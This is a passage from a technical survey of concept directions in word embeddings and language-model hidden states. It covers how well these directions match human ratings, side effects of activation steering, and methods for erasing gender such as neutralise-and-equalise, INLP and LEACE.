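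Single beliefs show the same pattern. Joseph and Morgan found that, with the best method for each dimension, the embeddings ranked 74.9% of beliefs correctly against other identities, and nearly all of the most extreme ones. On the dimension for Black people, the ranking was perfect for "thug" and "criminal" but not for "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan couldn't explain why. Researchers measuring mild or disputed associations should expect many errors.

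Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried to improve weak directions by using human ratings as well as seed words. They adjusted each direction so that the projections of the rated words matched ratings from Grand and colleagues, while keeping it close to the direction from the seed words. They held back a fifth of the words at a time and measured how often a held-back word was in the right order relative to another word, which would happen about half the time by guessing.

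| Category and property | Seed words only | Seed words and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sports by speed | 46% | 78% |
| States by cost | 46% | 83% |
| Animals by intelligence | 48% | 79% |
| Weather by temperature | 69% | 76% |
| Animals by danger | 70% | 84% |
| Names by gender | 87% | 87% |

The average gain was 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of combinations where seed words did worst, and 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. Ratings alone were nearly useless, with 54% of comparisons correct. The vectors have 300 dimensions and most categories have only about 50 words, so some direction will always fit the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki got a perfect fit even after scrambling the ratings.

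The scores in the last column, however, overstate how well the method predicts new words. Most of the comparisons are between a held-back word and a training word, and the procedure has already fitted the training word to its rating. A method that fitted the training words perfectly and put every new word in the middle would get 75% of these comparisons right. The size of the errors is a better measure. The median squared error was 0.7, on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. The ratings helped, but less than the rise from 46% to 78% suggests.

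### Twenty-eight scales in a language model

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the test to token embeddings, the fixed vectors a language model gives its tokens before any layer mixes in context. They used a survey by Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that are single tokens and 28 of the 40 scales. They dropped scales that nearly duplicated others, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few antonym pairs.

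The direction for each scale was the average of the difference vectors from ten antonym pairs, each first scaled to length 1. Each word's score on a scale was its cosine with that direction. In three sizes of Google's Gemma-3 model, *r* ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 28 scales. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gave similar but somewhat weaker results. Token embeddings therefore do roughly as well on this test as the older word embeddings did.

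The study mainly examines how the scales relate to one another. People who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the directions overlap in a similar way. Many pairs of directions in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma have cosines below 0.05, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of only 0.025. Scales that are more closely correlated in the survey ratings also tend to have directions with higher cosines (a correlation of 0.76).

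An and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of only 0.062 between their 732 directions and concluded that the directions covered distinct meanings. But each direction came from a single pair, and noise in single pairs hides overlap. Suppose two concepts have a true cosine of 0.3, and directions from different pairs for the same concept have a cosine of 0.2. A single-pair direction then has a cosine of √0.2 with its concept, so two such directions, one for each concept, have an expected cosine of 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. With ten pairs per concept, the expected cosine rises to about 0.21.

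Because the scales overlap, a few components can summarise them. Kozlowski and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the projections of the 301 words on the 28 directions, and the first three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the projections were uncorrelated, three components would account for 11%, or at most about 18% after allowing for chance correlations in a sample of only 301 words.

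The first component was good–bad in all three Gemma models, as it was in the survey. The second ranged from words such as "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which is not much like the strong–weak dimension that Osgood's tradition would predict. The third ranged roughly from calm to excited.

### What whitening takes away

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test after whitening the embeddings, a step that Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed because of how a model computes its output. Whitening replaces each vector **x** with Σ^(−1/2)**x**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary, so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Projections on two perpendicular directions are then uncorrelated across the vocabulary, even if they were correlated before.

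Suppose, as an invented example, that words have two coordinates. The first is good–bad, with a variance of 4 across the vocabulary, and the second is whatever is specific to kindness, with a variance of 1. If kind minus cruel is (2, 1), its dot product with a word at (x, y) is 2x + y. Whitening divides the first coordinate by its standard deviation, 2, so the direction becomes (1, 1), the word becomes (x/2, y), and their dot product becomes x/2 + y. The good–bad coordinate now counts half as much as the kindness coordinate, instead of twice as much.

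Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that people's ratings of a quality such as kindness depend partly on how good they think a thing is, so a direction with less of the good–bad component matches those ratings less closely. This is plausible, but whitening also enlarges every coordinate on which the vocabulary hardly varies, and some of those coordinates may be mostly noise, which could also lower the correlation. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but removing only the good–bad component would.

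### The same test on hidden states

Researchers usually steer models by changing hidden states in the middle layers, not token embeddings. So in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the work on the hidden states of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used all 360 words and 32 scales, and built each direction from ten antonym pairs as before. To get one vector per word, they put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and prompts.

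The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller model. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose layers where preliminary tests had shown clear structure, so these figures may not hold at other layers.

Three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' projections. That figure depends partly on the choice of words, because even directions with little overlap will have correlated projections if the words differ mainly in how good or bad they are. As a stricter test, Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed the 32 directions themselves. Three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% for perpendicular directions. The first component again matched good–bad. The second and third didn't individually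 match the survey's, but the three together covered much the same space.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation shows that a direction orders words much as people do, but not that it represents a single concept, because ratings on many scales partly reflect good–bad. Suppose ratings of kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8, and a direction that captures only good–bad correlates at 0.7 with ratings of goodness. It will then correlate with ratings of kindness at about 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, well within the range Kozlowski and colleagues report. A researcher who had built this direction from kind–cruel pairs and tested it only on kindness would count it as a success.

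To rule this out, the direction has to predict its own scale better than it predicts the others. With 28 scales, the researcher would correlate every direction with every set of ratings and check that kind–cruel correlates most strongly with the kindness ratings. Some ratings are easier to predict than others, for example because people agree more about them, so even a good kindness direction might correlate more strongly with the goodness ratings. The researcher would therefore also check that no other direction predicts the kindness ratings better than kind–cruel does.

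A partial correlation, which measures agreement with one scale while holding another constant, combines these comparisons in one number. For a direction *d*, kindness ratings *k* and goodness ratings *g*, it is

(r_dk − r_dg r_kg) / √((1 − r_dg²)(1 − r_kg²))

In this invented example, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is again 0.8:

| Direction | *r* with kindness | *r* with goodness | *r* with kindness, goodness held constant |
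|---|---|---|---|
| Contains only good–bad | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Also contains kindness | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The two directions look almost equally good if the researcher tests them only on kindness. Neither language-model study reports how well each direction predicts the other scales. About half of the variance in the token-embedding projections lies outside the first three components. Some of that variance could be specific to individual scales, but part of it must be noise.

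The 2018 version of the study by Grand and colleagues also checks the directions themselves. Each difference vector for a property, such as large minus small, had an average cosine of 0.53 with the average of the other eight for that property, but only 0.10 with the directions for other properties. However, the nine differences come from just six words, so pairs that share a word, such as large–small and large–tiny, tend to be similar whatever the words mean. Six unrelated words would give 0.43, so 0.53 is unimpressive. A fairer check would compare only differences that have no word in common.

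### Steering one scale and moving another

Overlap between directions matters more when someone uses them to change a model's output. If **a** and **b** are directions of length 1, moving a vector a distance *s* along **a** changes its projection on **b** by *s* times the cosine between **a** and **b**. If beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel have a cosine of 0.3, moving a vector 1 unit towards beautiful also moves it 0.3 units towards kind.

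Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the models' answers follow this rule. They asked a model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel" and recorded the probability of each answer. When they moved the token embedding of "winter" towards beautiful by 35% of its length and asked again, the probability of "kind" rose. Across all pairs of scales, this off-target effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

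Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relation when they changed the hidden states at the positions of the word being rated. The off-target effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. The larger model was harder to steer, so its weaker off-target effects don't mean that its scales were more separate.

Both experiments changed one word and had the model choose between two answers. Ong, Sim and colleagues instead studied whole responses in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and built a direction for each from prompts that express or suppress it. They steered three models with about 50 of these directions and had another language model score the responses on all 67 behaviours. In between a third and a half of the behaviour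 pairs they tested, steering one behaviour had a significant side effect on the other.

The cosine predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of their variation. The best of several related measures explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, but the side effects often differ. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the responses disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this, and no symmetric measure can predict both effects.

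To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues learned two things from about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses per model. One was a matrix *W* that predicts the hidden state at a later layer from the hidden state at the layer where the steering takes place. The other was a probe **r** for each behaviour, a direction at the later layer that best predicts the behaviour's score. If **v** is the steering direction, the forecast is

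predicted effect = (W**v**)·**r**

The forecast uses one behaviour's steering direction and the other's probe, so swapping the two behaviours can change it. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The size of an effect was easier to predict from which behaviours usually change a lot than from the method's forecast. The scores are also open to doubt because, although a second language model largely agreed with them, blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours that Ong and colleagues checked.

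The cosine rule therefore seems to work for the meaning of a single word in a short question, but much less well for behaviour in free text. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's cosine with the model's refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. This matters for safety checks, because developers sometimes treat a low cosine as a sign that a new steering direction won't affect refusals.

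## What removing the gender direction changed and what it left

Bolukbasi and colleagues built the gender direction to remove it. They wanted "nurse" to be no closer to "she" than to "he", while "queen" stayed female. By their own measures they largely succeeded, but later tests recovered much of the gender information from the modified embeddings.

### Neutralise and equalise

The procedure leaves gender in words that have it by definition, such as "brother" and "queen", and treats every other word as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 of the gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 among the 3 million entries of the Google News vectors.

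The first step, neutralise, subtracts a neutral word's projection on the gender direction *g* and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / |w − (w·g) g|

This doesn't yet put the word at equal distances from "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two also differ in directions other than *g*. The second step, equalise, removes their other differences. Let *n* be the midpoint of the pair after subtracting the midpoint's own projection on *g*. The two words become

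n + √(1 − |n|²) g  and  n − √(1 − |n|²) g

with the plus sign for the female word if *g* points towards the female end. The square root gives both vectors length 1. In this invented example, the first coordinate is the gender direction:

| | Original | After neutralise | After equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| grandmother | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.59, 0.7, 0.4) |
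| grandfather | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.59, 0.7, 0.4) |
| babysit · grandmother | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| babysit · grandfather | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The equality in the last column holds for every neutralised word and every equalised pair. The two members of a pair now differ only along *g*, and the neutralised word is perpendicular to *g*, so its dot products with both members are equal. All the vectors have length 1, so its distances to both members are equal too.

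Equalising also removes differences that some applications need, such as the extra meaning "grandfather" has as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances removing gender against keeping the original similarities between words, but it removed less of the bias.

### The first results

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best she–he analogies before and after the full procedure and showed them to crowd workers. The share that most workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores hardly changed on two word-similarity tests (62.3 to 62.4 and 54.5 to 54.1) and stayed at 57.0 on an analogy test.

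These results depend on which words the procedure treats as neutral. When Ethayarajh and colleagues applied it to vectors trained on Wikipedia, it kept 80.0% of the strongly gendered stereotyped analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. They blame the extended word list, which exempts "wolf cub" from neutralisation but not "godfather". They replaced the list with a rule that neutralises a word only if it projects further onto a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, than onto the gender direction. With this rule, 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones remained.

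Bolukbasi and colleagues also worried about indirect bias, meaning associations between two neutral words that come from gender. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was one of the occupations furthest towards "softball" on a softball–football direction. Removing *g* eliminated 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After the procedure, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations on the softball side, and "infielder" ranked higher.

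They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered this only as a promising example. Their measure couldn't have shown whether indirect bias remained, because it counts only the similarity that *g* contributes. It is therefore zero for any two neutralised words, even if they share other traces of gender.

### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for those traces in the neutralised Google News vectors. They left out words with gender in their definitions and labelled the rest by their projection on he minus she in the original vectors. They then tested whether they could recover these labels from the neutralised vectors. They did the same for GN-GloVe, a method by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues that trains new vectors and tries to confine gender to the last coordinate, which users can drop.

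The first test used k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the labels, to sort the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words into two clusters. The second test took 2,500 words of each kind, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
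|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers the old labels | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the profession's original projection onto the gender direction was 0.747 before the removal and 0.606 after. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

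These results are strong, but the labels cover more than unfair stereotypes. The most female-leaning words include "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male-leaning include "rookie" and "training camp". The clusters may partly reflect the separation of family and fashion from sport, which an embedding should preserve. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for sorting job applications could use such topics to favour men even without access to "he" or "she".

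### Why the leaning survives

Removing one direction barely changes how similar two neutral words are. If both have length 1 and the same projection *p* on *g*, their cosine *c* becomes

(c − p²) / (1 − p²)

Removing the gender direction lowers the cosine between two words from 0.5 to 0.45 if both have projections of 0.3, which is a strong leaning, and to 0.497 if both have projections of 0.08, the average for occupations. These changes are small enough that neighbouring words remain neighbours.

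A word's neighbours still reflect its old leaning because other features of words correlate with that leaning. For example, suppose *x* is a word's projection on the gender direction and *y* measures how strongly it is associated with texts about family rather than sport. Both follow a standard normal distribution across the vocabulary, and their correlation is 0.4. Words with *x* = 2 then have an average *y* of 0.8, and words with *x* = −2 have an average *y* of −0.8. Neutralising sets every *x* to zero and leaves *y* unchanged. A classifier that uses only the sign of *y* still recovers the old leaning 81% of the time for these words and 63% of the time across the whole vocabulary. A real embedding has hundreds of other coordinates that could improve this accuracy.

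Removing *g* would also remove these traces only if, across the vocabulary, projections on *g* were uncorrelated with projections on every direction perpendicular to it. Computing *g* from word pairs doesn't ensure this, because *she* minus *he* contains only the differences between those two words. It contains no information about what nurses, receptionists and caregivers have in common.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found a related effect when they compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia's text with that in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For "nurse", the female association was 0.190 in the text and 1.047 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it stayed at about 0.12. They attribute the increase to shared contexts, so some of the female association of "nurse" seems to come from the words that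 appear around it.

### A defence of the projection

Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless prove that removing directions can make a word unbiased by their definition. They call a word unbiased with respect to a set of word pairs if its co-occurrence statistic, such as pointwise mutual information, is the same for both members of every pair. A word meets this definition once we subtract its projection onto the whole space spanned by the pairs' differences.

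After the subtraction, the word's vector is perpendicular to every difference *x* − *y*. If each word's neighbour vector is a fixed multiple of its target vector, the word's vector is also perpendicular to the difference between the neighbour vectors of *x* and *y*. Its dot products with those two neighbour vectors are therefore equal, and these dot products are the co-occurrence statistics.

This requires vectors that reproduce the word counts exactly, which trained vectors don't. It also requires keeping the vectors at their original lengths and removing all the differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead rescaled the vectors and removed only the first principal component of the differences.

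Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the pairs in the set. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a word can still be biased with respect to policeman–policewoman after man–woman is removed, and they suggest that this may explain the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found. The two groups don't dispute each other's results, but they differ over what counts as removing bias. If "nurse" occurred equally often near "she" and "he" in a text, but still occurred mostly near the words that surround "receptionist", vectors trained on that text would satisfy the theorem and fail the clustering test.

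The theorem's definition is enough for comparing neutral words with the listed pairs, but not for training a classifier on the vectors, because the classifier can use everything else in them.

### From thirty-five projections to one

Ten hand-picked pairs may miss part of the concept, so another approach is to learn the directions from many labelled words. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

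They tested it on GloVe vectors with 7,500 female-leaning, 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 neutral words, again labelled by their projection on he minus she. Before the removal, a linear classifier separated female from male words perfectly. They also tried removing all ten differences that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, not only their first component, which is close to what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. A linear classifier still recovered the leaning of 80.7% of the words. Removing ten learned directions instead lowered this to 54.4%. The comparison favours the learned directions because they come from the same kind of labels as the test, but a user who cares about those labels needs that advantage.

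Many rounds of INLP do a lot of damage to the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on hidden states from BERT, which have 768 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection could achieve the same result. Their method, mean projection, averages the vectors of each class and removes the direction of the difference between the two averages, which makes the averages coincide. INLP needs more rounds because the direction found by its classifier, a support vector machine, depends mainly on the words near the boundary between the classes and much less on where most of each class lies.

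| Removed from the GloVe vectors | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | |
| Ten differences from hand-picked pairs | 80.7% | |
| Ten learned directions (INLP) | 54.4% | |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 49.3% | 85.0% |
| Mean projection, one direction | 50.6% | 81.6% |

Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while INLP changed 43. INLP's extra rounds also raised the embedding's agreement with human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, but this improvement had little to do with gender, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 0.478 by following their one projection with 34 random ones.

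The last column shows that a small neural network recovers most of the labels after either method. On the INLP vectors, however, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing, so a removal can pass one nonlinear test and fail another.

### When no linear predictor helps

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, explains why equal averages matter. Its central theorem is that linear predictors of a concept can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean vector. The theorem covers all convex losses, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

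If the classes share one mean vector, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's mean vector. Its output at the shared mean is the same for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. Adding a small weight on a direction to that guess changes the loss in proportion to the difference between the class means along that direction, so some small weight lowers the loss if the means differ along it.

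A direction *g* from ten pairs meets this condition only if it is parallel to the difference between the class means. In the example with gender and family, the two strongly leaning groups had means of (2, 0.8) and (−2, −0.8), which differ by (4, 1.6). The cosine between this difference and the gender direction (1, 0) is 0.93, but removing that direction still leaves 37% of the difference's length. The average of the ten differences does meet the condition for the twenty words in the pairs themselves, so a researcher who tested the removal only on those words would get a perfect result that might not hold for "nurse" or "carpentry".

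The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. For two classes with a mean difference *δ*, an overall mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Mean projection also subtracts a multiple of *δ*, but it sets the multiple by the ordinary projection of *x* on *δ*, while the formula above gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply removing a direction is equivalent to LEACE when the vectors have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every coordinate.

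The guarantee is incomplete even for linear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people or words when the means are equal. Suppose nine of ten female words score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine of ten male words score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both averages are zero, but a random female word outscores a random male word 81% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this pattern, because the best weight under its loss is zero. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness when they warn that outliers can mislead their method.

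Two groups can also have equal means across a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe biographies in which gender is hidden overall but recoverable among the nurses. This may explain a result in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's hidden states for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

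### Erasing concepts from language models

Erasing a concept at one layer of a language model may not be enough, because later layers can compute it again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore worked through the layers in order, fitting each erasure to hidden states already changed by the earlier ones. They removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24. A researcher with only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

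Gender is harder to isolate, because people usually want to remove stereotypes and keep factual information about gender. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) describes an attempt to do this in twelve layers of a language model with a method based on LEACE. The edit erased 304 to 782 dimensions per layer and deliberately preserved 12 to 22. It removed about 99% of the covariance between the hidden states and the stereotype signal, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

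A simpler approach uses the difference between the average hidden states of two groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies it to race and gender in hiring decisions. Instead of removing the projection, one can set it to a chosen value, which helps when zero isn't the neutral point. In the same study, models that looked fair in simple tests showed up to 12% bias once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's culture. A removal that passes a simple test may therefore still need testing with realistic prompts.

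The main remaining difficulty is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after linear erasure. Suppose the female vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the male ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every female vector and −1 for every male one. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier erasure methods, including several nonlinear ones, on BERT. Even the best of them left gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains a network to reduce every statistical dependence it can detect between the vectors and the concept. It brought the accuracy of the nonlinear classifiers the paper tried close to chance.

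Erasing gender also removes other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced this loss with a network that must reconstruct the original vector from the erased one and the gender label. On BERT, a classifier could then identify gender about 56% of the time, which is close to chance, and profession 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for profession with Obliviator. For a small LLaMA model, profession accuracy was 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

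*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that classifiers recover gender from GloVe vectors at close to chance after a projection removes an adjustable number of dimensions. None of these tests can rule out that a stronger classifier would succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method with a full guarantee of erasure, but the user has to know the distribution of the vectors, which is hard to estimate from little data.

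The guarantee of Simai and colleagues holds if training fully succeeds and everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. Stereotypes violate the second condition. If 90% of the nurses in a dataset are women, anyone who can tell that a biography describes a nurse can guess "woman" and be right 90% of the time, so no method can completely hide gender and still keep the profession. But Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced profession accuracy much less in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in BERT, so part of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender and profession.

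### Reading a concept and removing it

A direction can measure a concept well even if removing it leaves much of the concept recoverable. In the example with gender and family, *x* identifies every word's leaning correctly because the leaning is defined as the sign of *x*. Yet after *x* is removed, the sign of *y* still gives the right leaning for 81% of the strongly leaning words. A direction needs only enough information about a concept to rank words correctly, but removing it eliminates the concept only if the direction contains all the information that could be used to recover it. Gonen and Goldberg made the same distinction when they wrote that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

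Correlations with human ratings can support using a direction as a measure, but showing that a removal worked requires different evidence. A researcher has to train new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the changed vectors and check within subgroups such as a single profession. The labels should come from the words or texts that matter for the application, and the researcher should retrain any program that uses the vectors before the final test.

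The distinction also limits what an experiment on a language model can prove. A model that behaves the same after a gender direction is removed from its hidden states may still be using gender information from the remaining features. If its behaviour breaks down, the removal may also have erased other information, as the older method erased information about parts of speech.

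## Carrying the method over to contrast prompts in language models

In a language model, a word has no single vector to subtract, because its hidden state depends on the context. For example, "nurse" has different hidden states in "he is a nurse" and "she is a nurse". Researchers therefore subtract the hidden states of two texts, which can be identical except for one word. This gives a cleaner contrast than two separate words, but the difference also reflects things other than the intended concept, such as whether a text contains the answer "yes".

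### Gender pairs inside sentences

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, made this change with ELMo, an early language model that gives every occurrence of a word its own vector. They took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, such as "she", and wrote a second version of each with the gender swapped. They picked an occupation word in each sentence, such as "nurse", and subtracted its vector in one version from its vector in the other. The occupation word is the same in both versions, so the difference between its vectors comes only from the swap.

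Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues looked for the principal components of the differences. They found two main components instead of one. The first separated male from female contexts, and the second separated occupations such as lawyer and developer from ones such as nurse and cashier. One component would have been enough if the swap had moved every occupation word in the same way, so the swap's effect probably depends on the occupation. Zhao and colleagues also tried averaging an occupation word's vectors from the two versions, which reduced but didn't eliminate stereotyped errors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to.

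*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that ELMo's first layer, like older embeddings, is a lookup table with one vector per word, so the he–she difference alone gives a strong gender direction there. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) applied the definitional pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues to ELMo and found that profession words had less direct bias than in ordinary embeddings. Some of that drop may come from the number of dimensions, since ELMo's vectors normally have 1,024, where chance alone gives a direct bias of about 0.025, compared with 0.046 in 300 dimensions.

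Because each occurrence of a word has its own vector, a single pair of words supplies enough vectors for a principal component analysis. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, plotted the occurrences of "man" and "woman" this way, and the two words separated cleanly along the first component. When they added a second pair, the first component no longer separated the words by gender. It separated proper names from the other two words when the second pair was "Mary" and "John", and adults from children when it was "boy" and "girl".

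This probably happened because they analysed the words' vectors together without first subtracting each pair's mean. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is age, with man at (1, 3), woman at (−1, 3), boy at (1, −3) and girl at (−1, −3). The squared coordinates add up to 36 for age and 4 for gender, so the first principal component is age, with 90% of the variation. Subtracting each pair's mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both pairs, so all the remaining variation is in gender.

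The pair male–female did badly here too. ELMo's vectors for "man" and "woman" separated along the components computed from Mary–John, but not along those from male–female. Sedoc and Ungar explain that people rarely use "male" and "female" to refer to a person, and instead use the words for animals or to mark an exception, as in "the male model".

### Contexts that tell opposites apart

Antonyms lie close together in word embeddings because most contexts suit both. In a language model, a researcher can choose the contexts, as Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) did for antonyms in BERT in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. They used the SemAxis formula, which subtracts the average of one pole from the average of the other, with about ten WordNet adjectives per pole.

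They collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective, and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences in which BERT gave the antonyms a higher probability than the synonyms, and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable. A sentence like "the soup was too ___, so she blew on it" should pass this test for "hot", while "the soup was too ___" might not.

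They started with 723 axes. To check each one, they left out one adjective at a time and computed its cosine with the axis built from the others. They counted an axis as consistent if the left-out adjectives from each pole fell, on average, on the correct side.

| Vectors used | Average cosine | Consistent axes |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random contexts | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random contexts, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
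| BERT, selected contexts | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected contexts, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This alone raised BERT's average cosine above GloVe's. Selecting contexts also helped, but BERT needed both steps to produce a larger number of consistent axes than GloVe, and the difference was only nine. Using hidden states instead of word vectors did not improve the results by itself.

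### From one antonym pair to hundreds of prompts

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used differences between prompts to change what a model writes, with a method called Activation Addition. The method runs the model on two short prompts, subtracts their hidden states at one layer, and adds a multiple of this difference vector to the hidden states at the start of the user's prompt. If one prompt is shorter, the method pads it with spaces to match the other. Several of the prompt pairs that worked were antonyms, such as love–hate and anger–calm. Adding the vector at later layers had a stronger effect, but changing the last layer reliably broke the output's syntax.

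In language models, as in word embeddings, a single pair gives a noisy difference, so Contrastive Activation Addition, by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each pair consists of one question with two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. For honesty, the question could be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the matching answer and "No" as the other. The method records the hidden state at the answer token.

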